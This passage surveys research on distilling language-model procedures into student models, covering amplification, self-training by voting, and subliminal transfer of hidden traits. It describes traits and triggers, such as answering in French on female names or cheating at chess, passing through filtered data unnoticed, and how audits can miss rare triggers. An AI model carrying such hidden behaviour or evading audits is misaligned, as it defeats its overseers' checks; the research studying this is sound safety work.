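Christiano and colleagues are optimistic because the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do 10% better than one, the student still has something to learn. A gain of 10% per round would nearly double performance in seven rounds if the student kept all of it. The copies can also work one after another, and unlike the members of a human organisation, they have no conflicting interests. In one of the paper's examples, *H* might split a comparison of two plans for a public transport system into usefulness, cost and risk, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and so on.

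Errors can compound, as gains do. Suppose imperfect copying alone makes *X* get 1% of answers wrong at each new level of the permutation task, and any wrong sub-answer makes the final answer wrong. Each answer depends on two sub-answers, so an accuracy of *a* at one level becomes 0.99 × *a*² at the next. Starting from 99%, accuracy at the five levels is 99%, 97%, 93%, 86% and 73%.

In the experiment, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. By the same formula, 95% accuracy at the deepest level requires a copying error below 0.2%. *X* kept training on the easy powers while it learned the hard ones, so its early errors shrank. *H* could also return a question mark when sub-answers contradicted each other, which kept some errors out of the training data.

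The experiment is much weaker evidence about blind spots, because *H* split every question correctly. If the expert in the transport example never asks about wheelchair users, the recorded answers will leave them out, and the next round's assistants will learn to leave them out too. More rounds can't fix this. Repeated training may also pass on traits that are unrelated to any of the questions.

### Forty rounds of translation

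Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, repeated a cycle forty times with models from the GPT-3 family, although they used amplification only at the start. They had no human translations to train on. Their method had four stages:

1. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, translated 1,024 sentences from English to French and another 1,024 from French to English.
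2. A smaller model received three of these translations as examples in its prompt and translated four million sentences each way.
3. The researchers removed the examples and fine-tuned the smaller model to produce the translations without them. They then swapped inputs and outputs and trained it on the reversed pairs.
4. In each of forty rounds, the current model translated a million new sentences each way and trained on the reversed pairs.

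The amplification consists of a longer prompt, not extra calls. The reversal, known as back-translation, is the more important step. If the model turns a French sentence into poor English, the poor English becomes the input and the original French becomes the target. The model's errors therefore appear only in the inputs, and the targets are always text that a person wrote.

The table shows BLEU scores for English-to-French translation when each model learned from its own translations. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

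| Stage | 125 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt | 1.0 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| After distillation | 0.6 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| After the first reversed pairs | 7.9 | 29.8 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| After forty rounds | 30.5 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The largest model improved by almost nine points when it was trained on its own prompted translations, while the smallest model's translations were too poor to learn from and it got slightly worse. For the three larger models, the reversed pairs then helped more than all forty later rounds. The smallest model gained most of its ability during those rounds. When a model starts out this weak, its scores fluctuate between rounds at first but eventually rise.

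Han and colleagues also trained the small models on translations that GPT-3 produced using its own earlier translations as examples. GPT-3 scored 30.0 BLEU from English to French this way, and the 125-million-parameter student, which was 1,400 times smaller, scored 34.1. BLEU may exaggerate the student's advantage, because a large model loses points if it adds a stray comment to a good translation. From this high starting point, the forty rounds added at most 1.5 points into French. When half the text came from a new collection of English and French web pages, the final scores were 2.3 to 3.5 points higher, so fresh human text helped these students more than further rounds on the original collection did.

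The experiment does not show whether repeated amplification would have worked. Han and colleagues note that it was unclear how to keep fine-tuning a model to translate without examples while preserving its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which it needs to go through the amplification step again.

### What a second vote adds

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* provides some evidence about repeated amplification, although the researchers trained only one round of students. They had the largest version of PaLM solve each training question 32 times. They kept all the solutions that reached the most common answer and trained PaLM on them, some with the reasoning and some without. They then measured accuracy for single attempts and for a vote over 32 attempts.

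| Task | One attempt, before | Vote, before | One attempt, after | Vote, after | Added by vote, before | Added by vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| ARC (science) | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| ANLI-A2 (inference) | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
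| ANLI-A3 (inference) | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

On GSM8K, the student kept 95% of the gain from voting, and on three other tasks its single attempts scored higher than the untrained model's vote. Voting among the student's own attempts also improved every score, so a second round would have had a further gain to distill. But the average benefit of voting fell from 6.8 points for the untrained model to 3.4 for the student. If the benefit halved again with every round, all the rounds after the second would together add about as much as the second.

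The answers being voted on were also less varied. The researchers attribute to this the student's best results coming at a sampling temperature of 1.2, compared with 0.7 before. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that repeated self-improvement without new information typically stops after two or three rounds, whatever the model's capacity. One suggested cause is that the model settles on the same wrong answer to some questions, which further voting can't correct.

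Later methods vote more often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* takes a majority vote over the model's answers to each question in a new batch and rewards the solutions that match the majority. Each update is then a small round of the cycle, and training can collapse because the model keeps producing its own targets. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting also works only for answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers and multiple-choice letters. Plans for a transport system, for example, are unlikely to match exactly, so a vote would not produce a majority.

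### Three models that learn from each other

Among these language-model experiments, *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to iterated amplification. Three models answer a set of questions together. Each then trains separately on the joint answers, and the three trained models work together in the next round.

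Feng and colleagues used two main groups of models. One consisted of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with extra training in a different field. The other combined the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models collaborated in four main ways:

- **Routing.** A separate model picks the one most likely to answer well.
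- **Debate.** The models debate as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, and the best of them writes the final answer.
- **Averaging.** The software averages the models' probabilities for each next token.
- **Merging.** The software combines the models' weights into a single network.

Averaging and merging were used only with the specialised Qwen models, which share a design and a vocabulary. Three other methods, tested on two tasks, also produced improvements.

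Over fifteen test sets, individual models improved by an average of 8.0% and the joint systems by 14.9%. Feng and colleagues ran up to three rounds, a limit set by their computing budget, and chose the best round using a separate set of questions. They plot some results by round, but their averages don't separate what each round added, and they don't identify a point at which the gains level off.

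The next table gives accuracy for the three general-purpose models with debate. Each student trained on an equal mix of the joint answers, the best model's answers and its own.

| Test | Average model, before | Average model, after | Best model, before | Best model, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.0 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 84.3 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| TheoremQA | 27.1 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 32.8 |
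| GPQA | 25.9 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 22.2 | 36.4 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, debate scored 1.6 points higher than the average model before training and 4.3 points higher afterwards. This fits the optimistic case, since debate still improved on the students. But the best single model scored 81.7% before training, which is higher than debate scored after training. Results on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, were similar. Part of the average gain may come from weaker models catching up with the strongest one. The best model also improved by two or three points, although on GPQA's 99 science questions that means only two more correct answers.

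Practice may account for some of the improvement. On mathematics questions about tables, the three specialised models averaged 61.9% individually, but their debate scored only 42.5%. After training on the debate's answers alone, the models averaged 72.5%. They seem unlikely to have learned much mathematics from a debate that scored so much lower than they did. They may have learned to present their answers in the right form, or benefited from more practice on the task. Feng and colleagues compare their loop with three other multi-model methods, but they don't report a control in which each model trains only on its own answers.

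Errors did compound in one set-up that combined the specialised models by averaging and trained them on the mixed answers. The models' average score on MATH fell from 77.4% to 62.0%, and the joint system's score fell from 68.1% to 46.2%. The joint system had started out worse than its members, and each round trained them on its mistakes.

Differences between the models seem to help. With routing and debate, the specialised group improved by 19.6%, compared with 10.0% for the general-purpose group. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains several copies of one model, each on different data that the copies generated together. It reports that the copies keep reasoning in varied ways and improve for many more rounds than a single model trained on its own output.

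### Where does new information come from?

These results raise the question of what a model can gain by training on its own text. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) asked whether a model could improve without limit by writing short stories and training on the ones a filter picked as best. The post suggests that the model stops improving once the filter can't tell good stories from better ones. In a comment, gwern proposed a different question: "where is new information coming from?"

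Gwern argues that a Go program can keep learning from its own games because the rules determine who won, and searching through possible moves reveals consequences the program had not yet learned. But a model cannot work out the gender of a French noun it has never encountered by reasoning alone. On this view, GPT-3's translations taught the small models very little French and mainly showed them which of many possible tasks to perform. A majority vote likewise strengthens an ability the model already has, and gwern calls this a trick that works only once, apart from some tidying up in later rounds.

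The PaLM results partly support this. A second vote added only half as much as the first, though on GSM8K that was still 8.6 points, too large a gain to count as minor cleanup. Han and colleagues' distillation step also fits. Their forty rounds of back-translation fit less well, but those rounds had outside information in the form of millions of sentences written by people. The smallest model could learn French from these sentences even though nobody supplied translations.

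The training questions can also provide information. PaLM's single-attempt score on GSM8K rose to 66.2% when it trained on questions it had generated from ten real examples, compared with 73.5% when it trained on the real training questions. Neither version used an answer key. The real questions may have been more varied or more like the test questions.

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "information". *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) starts from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let *M* be an unknown fact about the world, *D* the data that a model has, and *Y* anything computed from *D* alone. Then

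*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If *D* says nothing about a noun's gender, neither does any amount of text that the model writes from *D*. Observation, experiment or an independent check can supply what is missing.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that this is the wrong measure for learners with limited computing power. For such a learner, computation can create useful information, as when AlphaZero discovered strategies by playing against itself. In the permutation task, a simple case, the table for σ already determines σ⁶³, so a list of 63rd powers adds no information in the theorem's sense. But a network that can't work out a 63rd power in one pass still learns a great deal from the list.

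The two positions are compatible, and the paper on lossy compression accepts that more computation can make existing information easier to use. They lead to a practical test, which is whether someone with unlimited time could work out the answer from what the model already has. If they could, a procedure can in principle find the answer and a student can learn it. Otherwise, the procedure needs an outside source of information.

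By this test, the steps in a multi-call procedure differ. A web search or a program run on real data can add facts, and a proof checker can reject a wrong derivation even when every copy of the model accepts it. Collaboration between different models can give one model information that another has, but only until they have shared it all. Rewording a question adds no information, but it can help a model that misreads the original, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Once a student model reads the original correctly, rewording it no longer helps. An exception is a rewording prompt that includes a person's advice, because the advice is new information.

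Even a source of new information is useful only at the right level of difficulty. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) divides the information in training data into structure that a learner of a given size can extract and what remains unpredictable to it. Very easy data contain little of either, while data that are too hard look like noise. For a network that has just mastered squares and cubes, questions about fourth to seventh powers contain structure it can learn, but questions about 60th powers may look random. Splitting questions in half supplies suitable exercises as the network improves.

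### From small models to stronger ones

A small model may fail to improve itself because its procedure produces poor answers, even though it could learn from better ones. The PaLM researchers tried the same voting method on UL2, a much weaker model. Voting raised its score on GSM8K from 5.4% to 6.4%, and after training, a single attempt scored 6.1%. The smallest version of PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 5.0% to 33.4% after training on the largest version's majority solutions. The two small models differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that UL2's main obstacle was the quality of its recorded answers.

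*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports similar difficulties in newer models. A model with 1 billion parameters often replaced correct answers with wrong ones when revising its work. A 4-billion-parameter model learned through self-training to solve puzzles about two or three people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. Without correct answers to train on, it did not progress to puzzles with six to eight people. Models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of feedback. However, the paper cites successful self-improvement in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so there is no fixed minimum size.

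These failures are therefore weak evidence that the cycle would fail with a stronger model. A stronger model may gain more from the first round because it can judge and correct its answers more reliably. But it may not benefit from more rounds, since *Mind the Gap* found the same early limit at every model capacity.

Extrapolating from the successes is also risky. Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks into useful parts. PaLM and GPT-3 had little training specific to the tasks in these studies, so they probably had a lot of unused ability. Current reasoning models have already trained extensively on their own attempts at mathematics. As gwern notes, a model heavily trained on a task may have no hidden ability left to bring out. A 17-point gain from one round of voting in 2022 is a poor guide to what such a model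 would gain.

Iterated amplification is meant to answer questions that experts can't answer alone, but all these experiments used tests with known answers. Feng and colleagues used those answers to find that averaging had made their models worse at mathematics. Without them, the models might only have seemed to agree with each other more. A useful trial with a stronger model would keep the known answers out of both training and the choice of rounds, and continue well past the third round. It would score the student and the procedure separately in each round, to show whether the procedure still improved on the student and how much of that improvement the next student learned.

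## Hidden traits passed on and visible steps lost

A test score covers only what the experimenter chose to measure. A student may learn traits of its teacher beyond the intended behaviour, as when small models copied ChatGPT's confident tone but not its knowledge. Some traits pass to the student even when nobody can find them by reading the recorded pairs. If the student answers directly, a person who doubts an answer has no drafts or sub-answers to check.

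### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that have nothing to do with it. They called the effect subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A standing instruction such as "You love owls" gives the teacher its preference.
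2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, it writes 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on.
3. A program discards any reply that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. The student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining pairs without the instruction about owls.

After training, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal and mentions owls in answers to everyday questions. Experimenters use the same training loss to distil multi-call procedures.

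The strength of the effect depends on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, and 87% of the time when trained with an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. They suggest that a preference is a simple change to the model, and that a tightly restricted student learns it because it has little room to memorise separate lists. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on a strong preference. Low-rank adapters are a standard way to make fine-tuning cheaper, so a developer could easily choose a set-up with strong transfer.

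Asking a student model directly about a trait may not reveal it. Many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

Skills can pass on as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer everyday instructions. They removed every instruction-answer pair that mentioned spelling or counting letters, leaving 11,000 pairs. After training on these, a student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. When adapters changed only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

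In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Students trained on the written lists alone, as in ordinary recorded pairs, needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000 to pick up the rule, and they answered in French on at most 17.0% of prompts with female names.

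### Why a shared base model matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the transfer with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The researchers measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

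On this account, the shift makes a model more likely to talk about owls and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. The effect on numbers has no meaning and depends on the model's particular weights. A student with the same weights can match the numbers by adopting the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a model with different weights, the shift that produces that preference affects numbers differently. For example, Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from OLMo-3 made Qwen's number lists harder for OLMo-3 to predict.

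Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work out the mathematics for a teacher with a small steering vector *v*. The student starts from the same model with no vector and learns one from the teacher's number lists. Apart from sampling noise, its first training step points in the direction

*Fv*,

where the matrix *F* measures how strongly each change in the activations affects the predicted numbers. *F* has no negative eigenvalues, so *v* · *Fv* ≥ 0, and the step cannot point away from the teacher's vector. The derivation assumes that teacher and student respond to a vector in the same way, so it gives no such guarantee for a student with a different base model.

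The first step still captures *v* poorly, because it mostly follows the directions that affect the numbers strongly. After *k* steps with learning rate *η*, the student has recovered a share

1 − (1 − *ηλ*)ᵏ

of the part of *v* that lies along a direction with eigenvalue *λ*. With *η* = 1, a direction with *λ* = 1 is complete after one step. A direction with *λ* = 0.01 is 1% complete after one step and 63% complete after a hundred.

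Sampling noise makes the weak directions harder to learn from written text. Chen and colleagues' formula implies that, once the student has completely fitted *N* sampled tokens, the typical error in a direction is 1/√(*λN*). With 10,000 tokens, that is 0.01 for the strong direction and 0.1 for the weak one, and reducing the weak direction's error to 0.01 would take a million tokens. In their experiments, students given the teacher's full probabilities recovered *v* almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while students given only the written numbers fell well short even with tens of thousands.

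Steering vectors may not explain every case. The best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting reached 48.8%, well below their best student. On counts above the training range, the vector got none right, while that student got 11.1% right.

There is also some dispute about whether a different base model prevents the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counter's everyday answers, and it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. In one such experiment, a teacher that favored something like the United Kingdom answered ordinary questions, and filters removed every answer that referred to the favored subject. Feng and colleagues report that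 later investigators still found faint hints of the preference in the remaining text, which people and models could often identify. In such cases, the student may simply be learning from what the text means.

### Which distillation experiments are exposed?

A hidden trait passes on most easily when teacher and student start from the same weights, there are many examples, and the student learns from full probabilities. Yu and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2 meet the first condition, as do the experiments where PaLM learned from its own majority answers. However, a trait can pass on only if the teacher has it and the student doesn't, and when both are the same unmodified model, they differ only in the procedure's prompts. A prompt that casts the model as a harsh critic might make the student harsher in other conversations, much as the instruction to love owls affected everyday answers.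 The test scores from the Llama-2 and PaLM experiments measure performance on the distilled tasks, so they don't rule this out.

The risk is greater if the teacher has had extra training that the student lacks. The student could then pick up a side effect of that training that is unrelated to the recorded task. Iterated amplification also carries this risk because teachers and students in successive rounds often share a base model.

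Instructor's summariser is less likely to pick up hidden traits, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 presumably have different base weights and it trains on only twenty summaries, compared with thousands of examples in these demonstrations. Students from a different model family than their teacher, such as the Qwen models that learned mathematics from DeepSeek-R1, also lack the shared weights. But any student can still learn biases from the meaning of the text. If GPT-4 tends to leave a certain kind of fact out of its summaries, the student can learn to leave it out too.

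Recording only final outputs probably reduces the transfer of hidden traits, because the student sees less of the teacher's text. Meta's judging student trained on verdicts of about four tokens, which can carry little hidden signal. A consistency filter offers much less protection, since every run of the teacher has the same trait.

### Do traits grow over repeated training?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that a trait passed on in one round rarely grows stronger over many rounds when models simply imitate their predecessors. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

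The researchers trained a model to show one of seven traits: a mystical tone, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or a tendency to give harmful advice. They then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

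In the first method, each cycle started again from the original model and trained it on chat answers. Traits mostly held steady or faded. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40, but when the first model had trained on 26, the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Larger training sets kept traits steady, in one case for at least twenty cycles. Roe and colleagues repeated the run in which optimism had grown ten times, with the same first model and new random seeds, and optimism grew in none of the repeats. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten.

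In the second method, models trained on free-form documents. Across 270 trials with three of the traits, only 12 (4.4%) showed amplification. When traits grew under either of these methods, the writing usually got worse, and one of the optimistic chat models ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

The third method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour one answer over another. Here the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Each cycle continued from the latest weights. Traits grew under many settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often stayed fairly coherent. When each cycle restarted from the original model instead, most of the growth disappeared. It remained in only one configuration, where it stopped after the second cycle.

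Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of training. A model that imitates its predecessor copies a fixed target imperfectly, while continual preference training pushes each model further from the original.

These results are reassuring for repeated ordinary fine-tuning on recorded outputs, but none of the models ran a multi-call procedure. If a judge inside the procedure always favours agreeable answers, it could push each round in the same direction, as the preference training did. The experiments were also small, with twelve test questions per trait. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a political bias did grow as GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own documents.

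### Abilities that stay behind

A student may also fail to learn abilities that its teacher has but does not show. Developers can train a model to stop using an unwanted ability, a process called unlearning, but a little fine-tuning often brings the ability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to remove these hidden abilities.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model they had trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model until its outputs closely matched the English-only model's in both languages. They did the same with a network that started from random weights. When they fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized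 network took about as long as the English-only model. Training the bilingual model to match outputs had hidden its Korean without removing it from the weights.

No developer has a perfectly filtered model to copy, so the researchers also tested a practical version. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with existing unlearning methods, then trained a randomly initialised student on that model's outputs. They did the same for arithmetic, removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The students relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them.

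Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also started students from damaged copies of the teacher. If *θ* stands for the teacher's weights and *N* for random noise, the student starts from

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*.

The student starts as an exact copy when *α* = 0 and from scratch when *α* and *β* are both 1. Raising *α* made the ability harder to restore but increased the training needed to repair the rest. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It required labels for 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering would require labels for all of it.

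The results were less clear on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Distillation made it harder to restore the biology and cyber knowledge removed from Gemma-2-2B, but the model's score on general exam questions fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained the students too little, on text equal in size to 0.015% of the original pre-training data.

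The students' starting points probably explain much of the difference between these findings and the letter-counting experiment, in which a student picked up a skill from answers that did not show it. That student shared its teacher's base model, while Lee and colleagues' students started from random or damaged weights. Most students in ordinary distillation start as intact pre-trained models, so the process is unlikely to remove much of what they already know. For example, training GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's summaries leaves GPT-3.5's existing knowledge largely in place.

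### Choosing what to distil

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes using the same approach against unwanted tendencies. To make a model capable enough, a developer may have to train it on tasks where it also learns to cheat. The trained model can then easily produce examples on almost any kind of input. The developer can choose inputs on which it behaves well, remove any examples that still contain cheating, and use the remaining examples to train a weaker model that has no known problems. If cheating made the first model deceptive in other ways, the second might not become deceptive.

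Filtering should work better at this stage than during the original training. In the original training, a model trained to score well may learn to cheat in ways the filter misses, and some partly dishonest attempts may be too useful as training data to discard.

Redwood Research describes several ways the plan could fail. The examples may include sabotage too subtle for people or software to notice. Even harmless examples might reveal enough about the teacher for the student to develop similar internal workings. Or the problem may come from something distillation leaves in place, such as a general tendency of capable models to become deceptive in training. Redwood Research calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and says their effectiveness is hard to judge.

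Subliminal learning makes the second failure more plausible. The cheapest version of the plan distils what a model learned by reinforcement learning back into its original base model, so teacher and student share their starting weights. Dubiński and colleagues tested a related case with a model steered to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained on number lists generated by this model cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. These students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, and training on written outputs alone may have less effect. A student with an unrelated base model should be safer, but it may need more training to reach the same ability.

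### Steps that a person can inspect

A multi-call procedure leaves a record that people can read. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought, 2023) argues for building systems out of steps that people understand and checking each one. The quality of a long-range forecast, for example, depends on its assumptions and evidence, and nobody can compare it with the outcome for years. Training a model on ratings of its final answers may teach it to give answers that only look good, or even to deceive its raters.

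One of Ought's examples is a program that reads reports of medical trials and decides whether each trial used a placebo. The first version selected one paragraph as the most relevant and answered from it, and it was right on 71% of 48 trials. Ought's software stores the input and output of every call, and these records showed that in all 14 errors, the first step had missed the clearest passage about the placebo.

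The improved program examined every paragraph and separately listed the groups of patients to see whether one had received a placebo. It got 98% right. The developers could see from the records that nearly all of the improvement came from the paragraph checks rather than the list of groups. They could not have learned this from a student trained on the program's final answers.

A keyword search scored 94% on the same question, so the long procedure was hardly necessary there. The procedure was more useful for describing the placebo, where it got 65% right and the keyword search got 10%, though on only 20 trials.

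Readable steps let a developer find the call that failed, although each call still computes a great deal that it does not write down. A pipeline of small models keeps this advantage, but a student that answers directly loses it. Reppert and colleagues warned that without better tools, training on outcomes would eventually outperform systems built from readable steps, and distillation adds a financial reason to give those steps up.

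### Auditing a student by re-running the procedure

The procedure still exists after distillation, so a developer can use the student for everyday work and run the procedure on a random sample of inputs as a check. If the two disagree on a share *r* of inputs, the chance of finding at least one disagreement in *n* audits is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*), or roughly 3/*r* when *r* is small. The table applies this to Instructor's summariser, whose full procedure cost 64.5 cents per summary.

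| Share of inputs with a disagreement | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $19 |
| 5% | 59 | $38 |
| 1% | 299 | $193 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $1,932 |

For 10,000 summaries, the student costs about $100 and the procedure $6,450. Adding 299 audits brings the student's total to $293, still less than 5% of the procedure's cost. Looking for disagreements as rare as one in a thousand would cost about a third as much as running the procedure on all 10,000.

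Two summaries of the same article will almost always differ in wording, so someone must decide which differences matter. The procedure may also give inconsistent results, as Branch-Solve-Merge often did when the order of the two answers it was judging was reversed. An auditor therefore needs to know how often two runs of the procedure disagree. Suppose two runs disagree on 10% of inputs, and the student disagrees with the procedure on 12%. With separate random samples, detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level requires about 3,800 inputs for each comparison.

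Rare triggers are harder to find. Suppose a student has picked up the rule about French, but only one prompt in 10,000 contains a female name. If it answers 23.5% of those prompts in French, the behavior appears in about one of every 43,000 prompts overall, and an auditor would need to check about 127,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who already suspects the trigger can test it directly with a few dozen prompts, but random sampling is little help in finding an unsuspected one.

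When the student and the procedure disagree, the auditor can read the procedure's steps and may be able to tell which answer is right. Even if they agree, the student may have reached the answer in a different way from the one the steps show. For example, Yu and colleagues' trivia student may have learned to choose whichever answer the user doubted, and an audit on similar questions would often miss this. The student and the procedure may also agree on a wrong answer if the procedure calls a model with the same fault as the student, so some audits should check the student against known answers or an unrelated model.

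In iterated amplification, the sub-answers come from an earlier student. If that student leaves no steps of its own, the auditor has to run the procedure on the sub-answers too. In Christiano and colleagues' permutation task, a 63rd power depends on two 31st powers, four 15th powers, eight 7th powers and sixteen cubes, so a complete check takes 31 runs of the program that splits the questions. Following one randomly chosen branch takes only five runs, but has a one-in-sixteen chance of including a particular wrong cube. With a hundred sub-questions at each step, a complete check of three levels takes 10,101 runs, and a single branch has a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching a particular error at the bottom.
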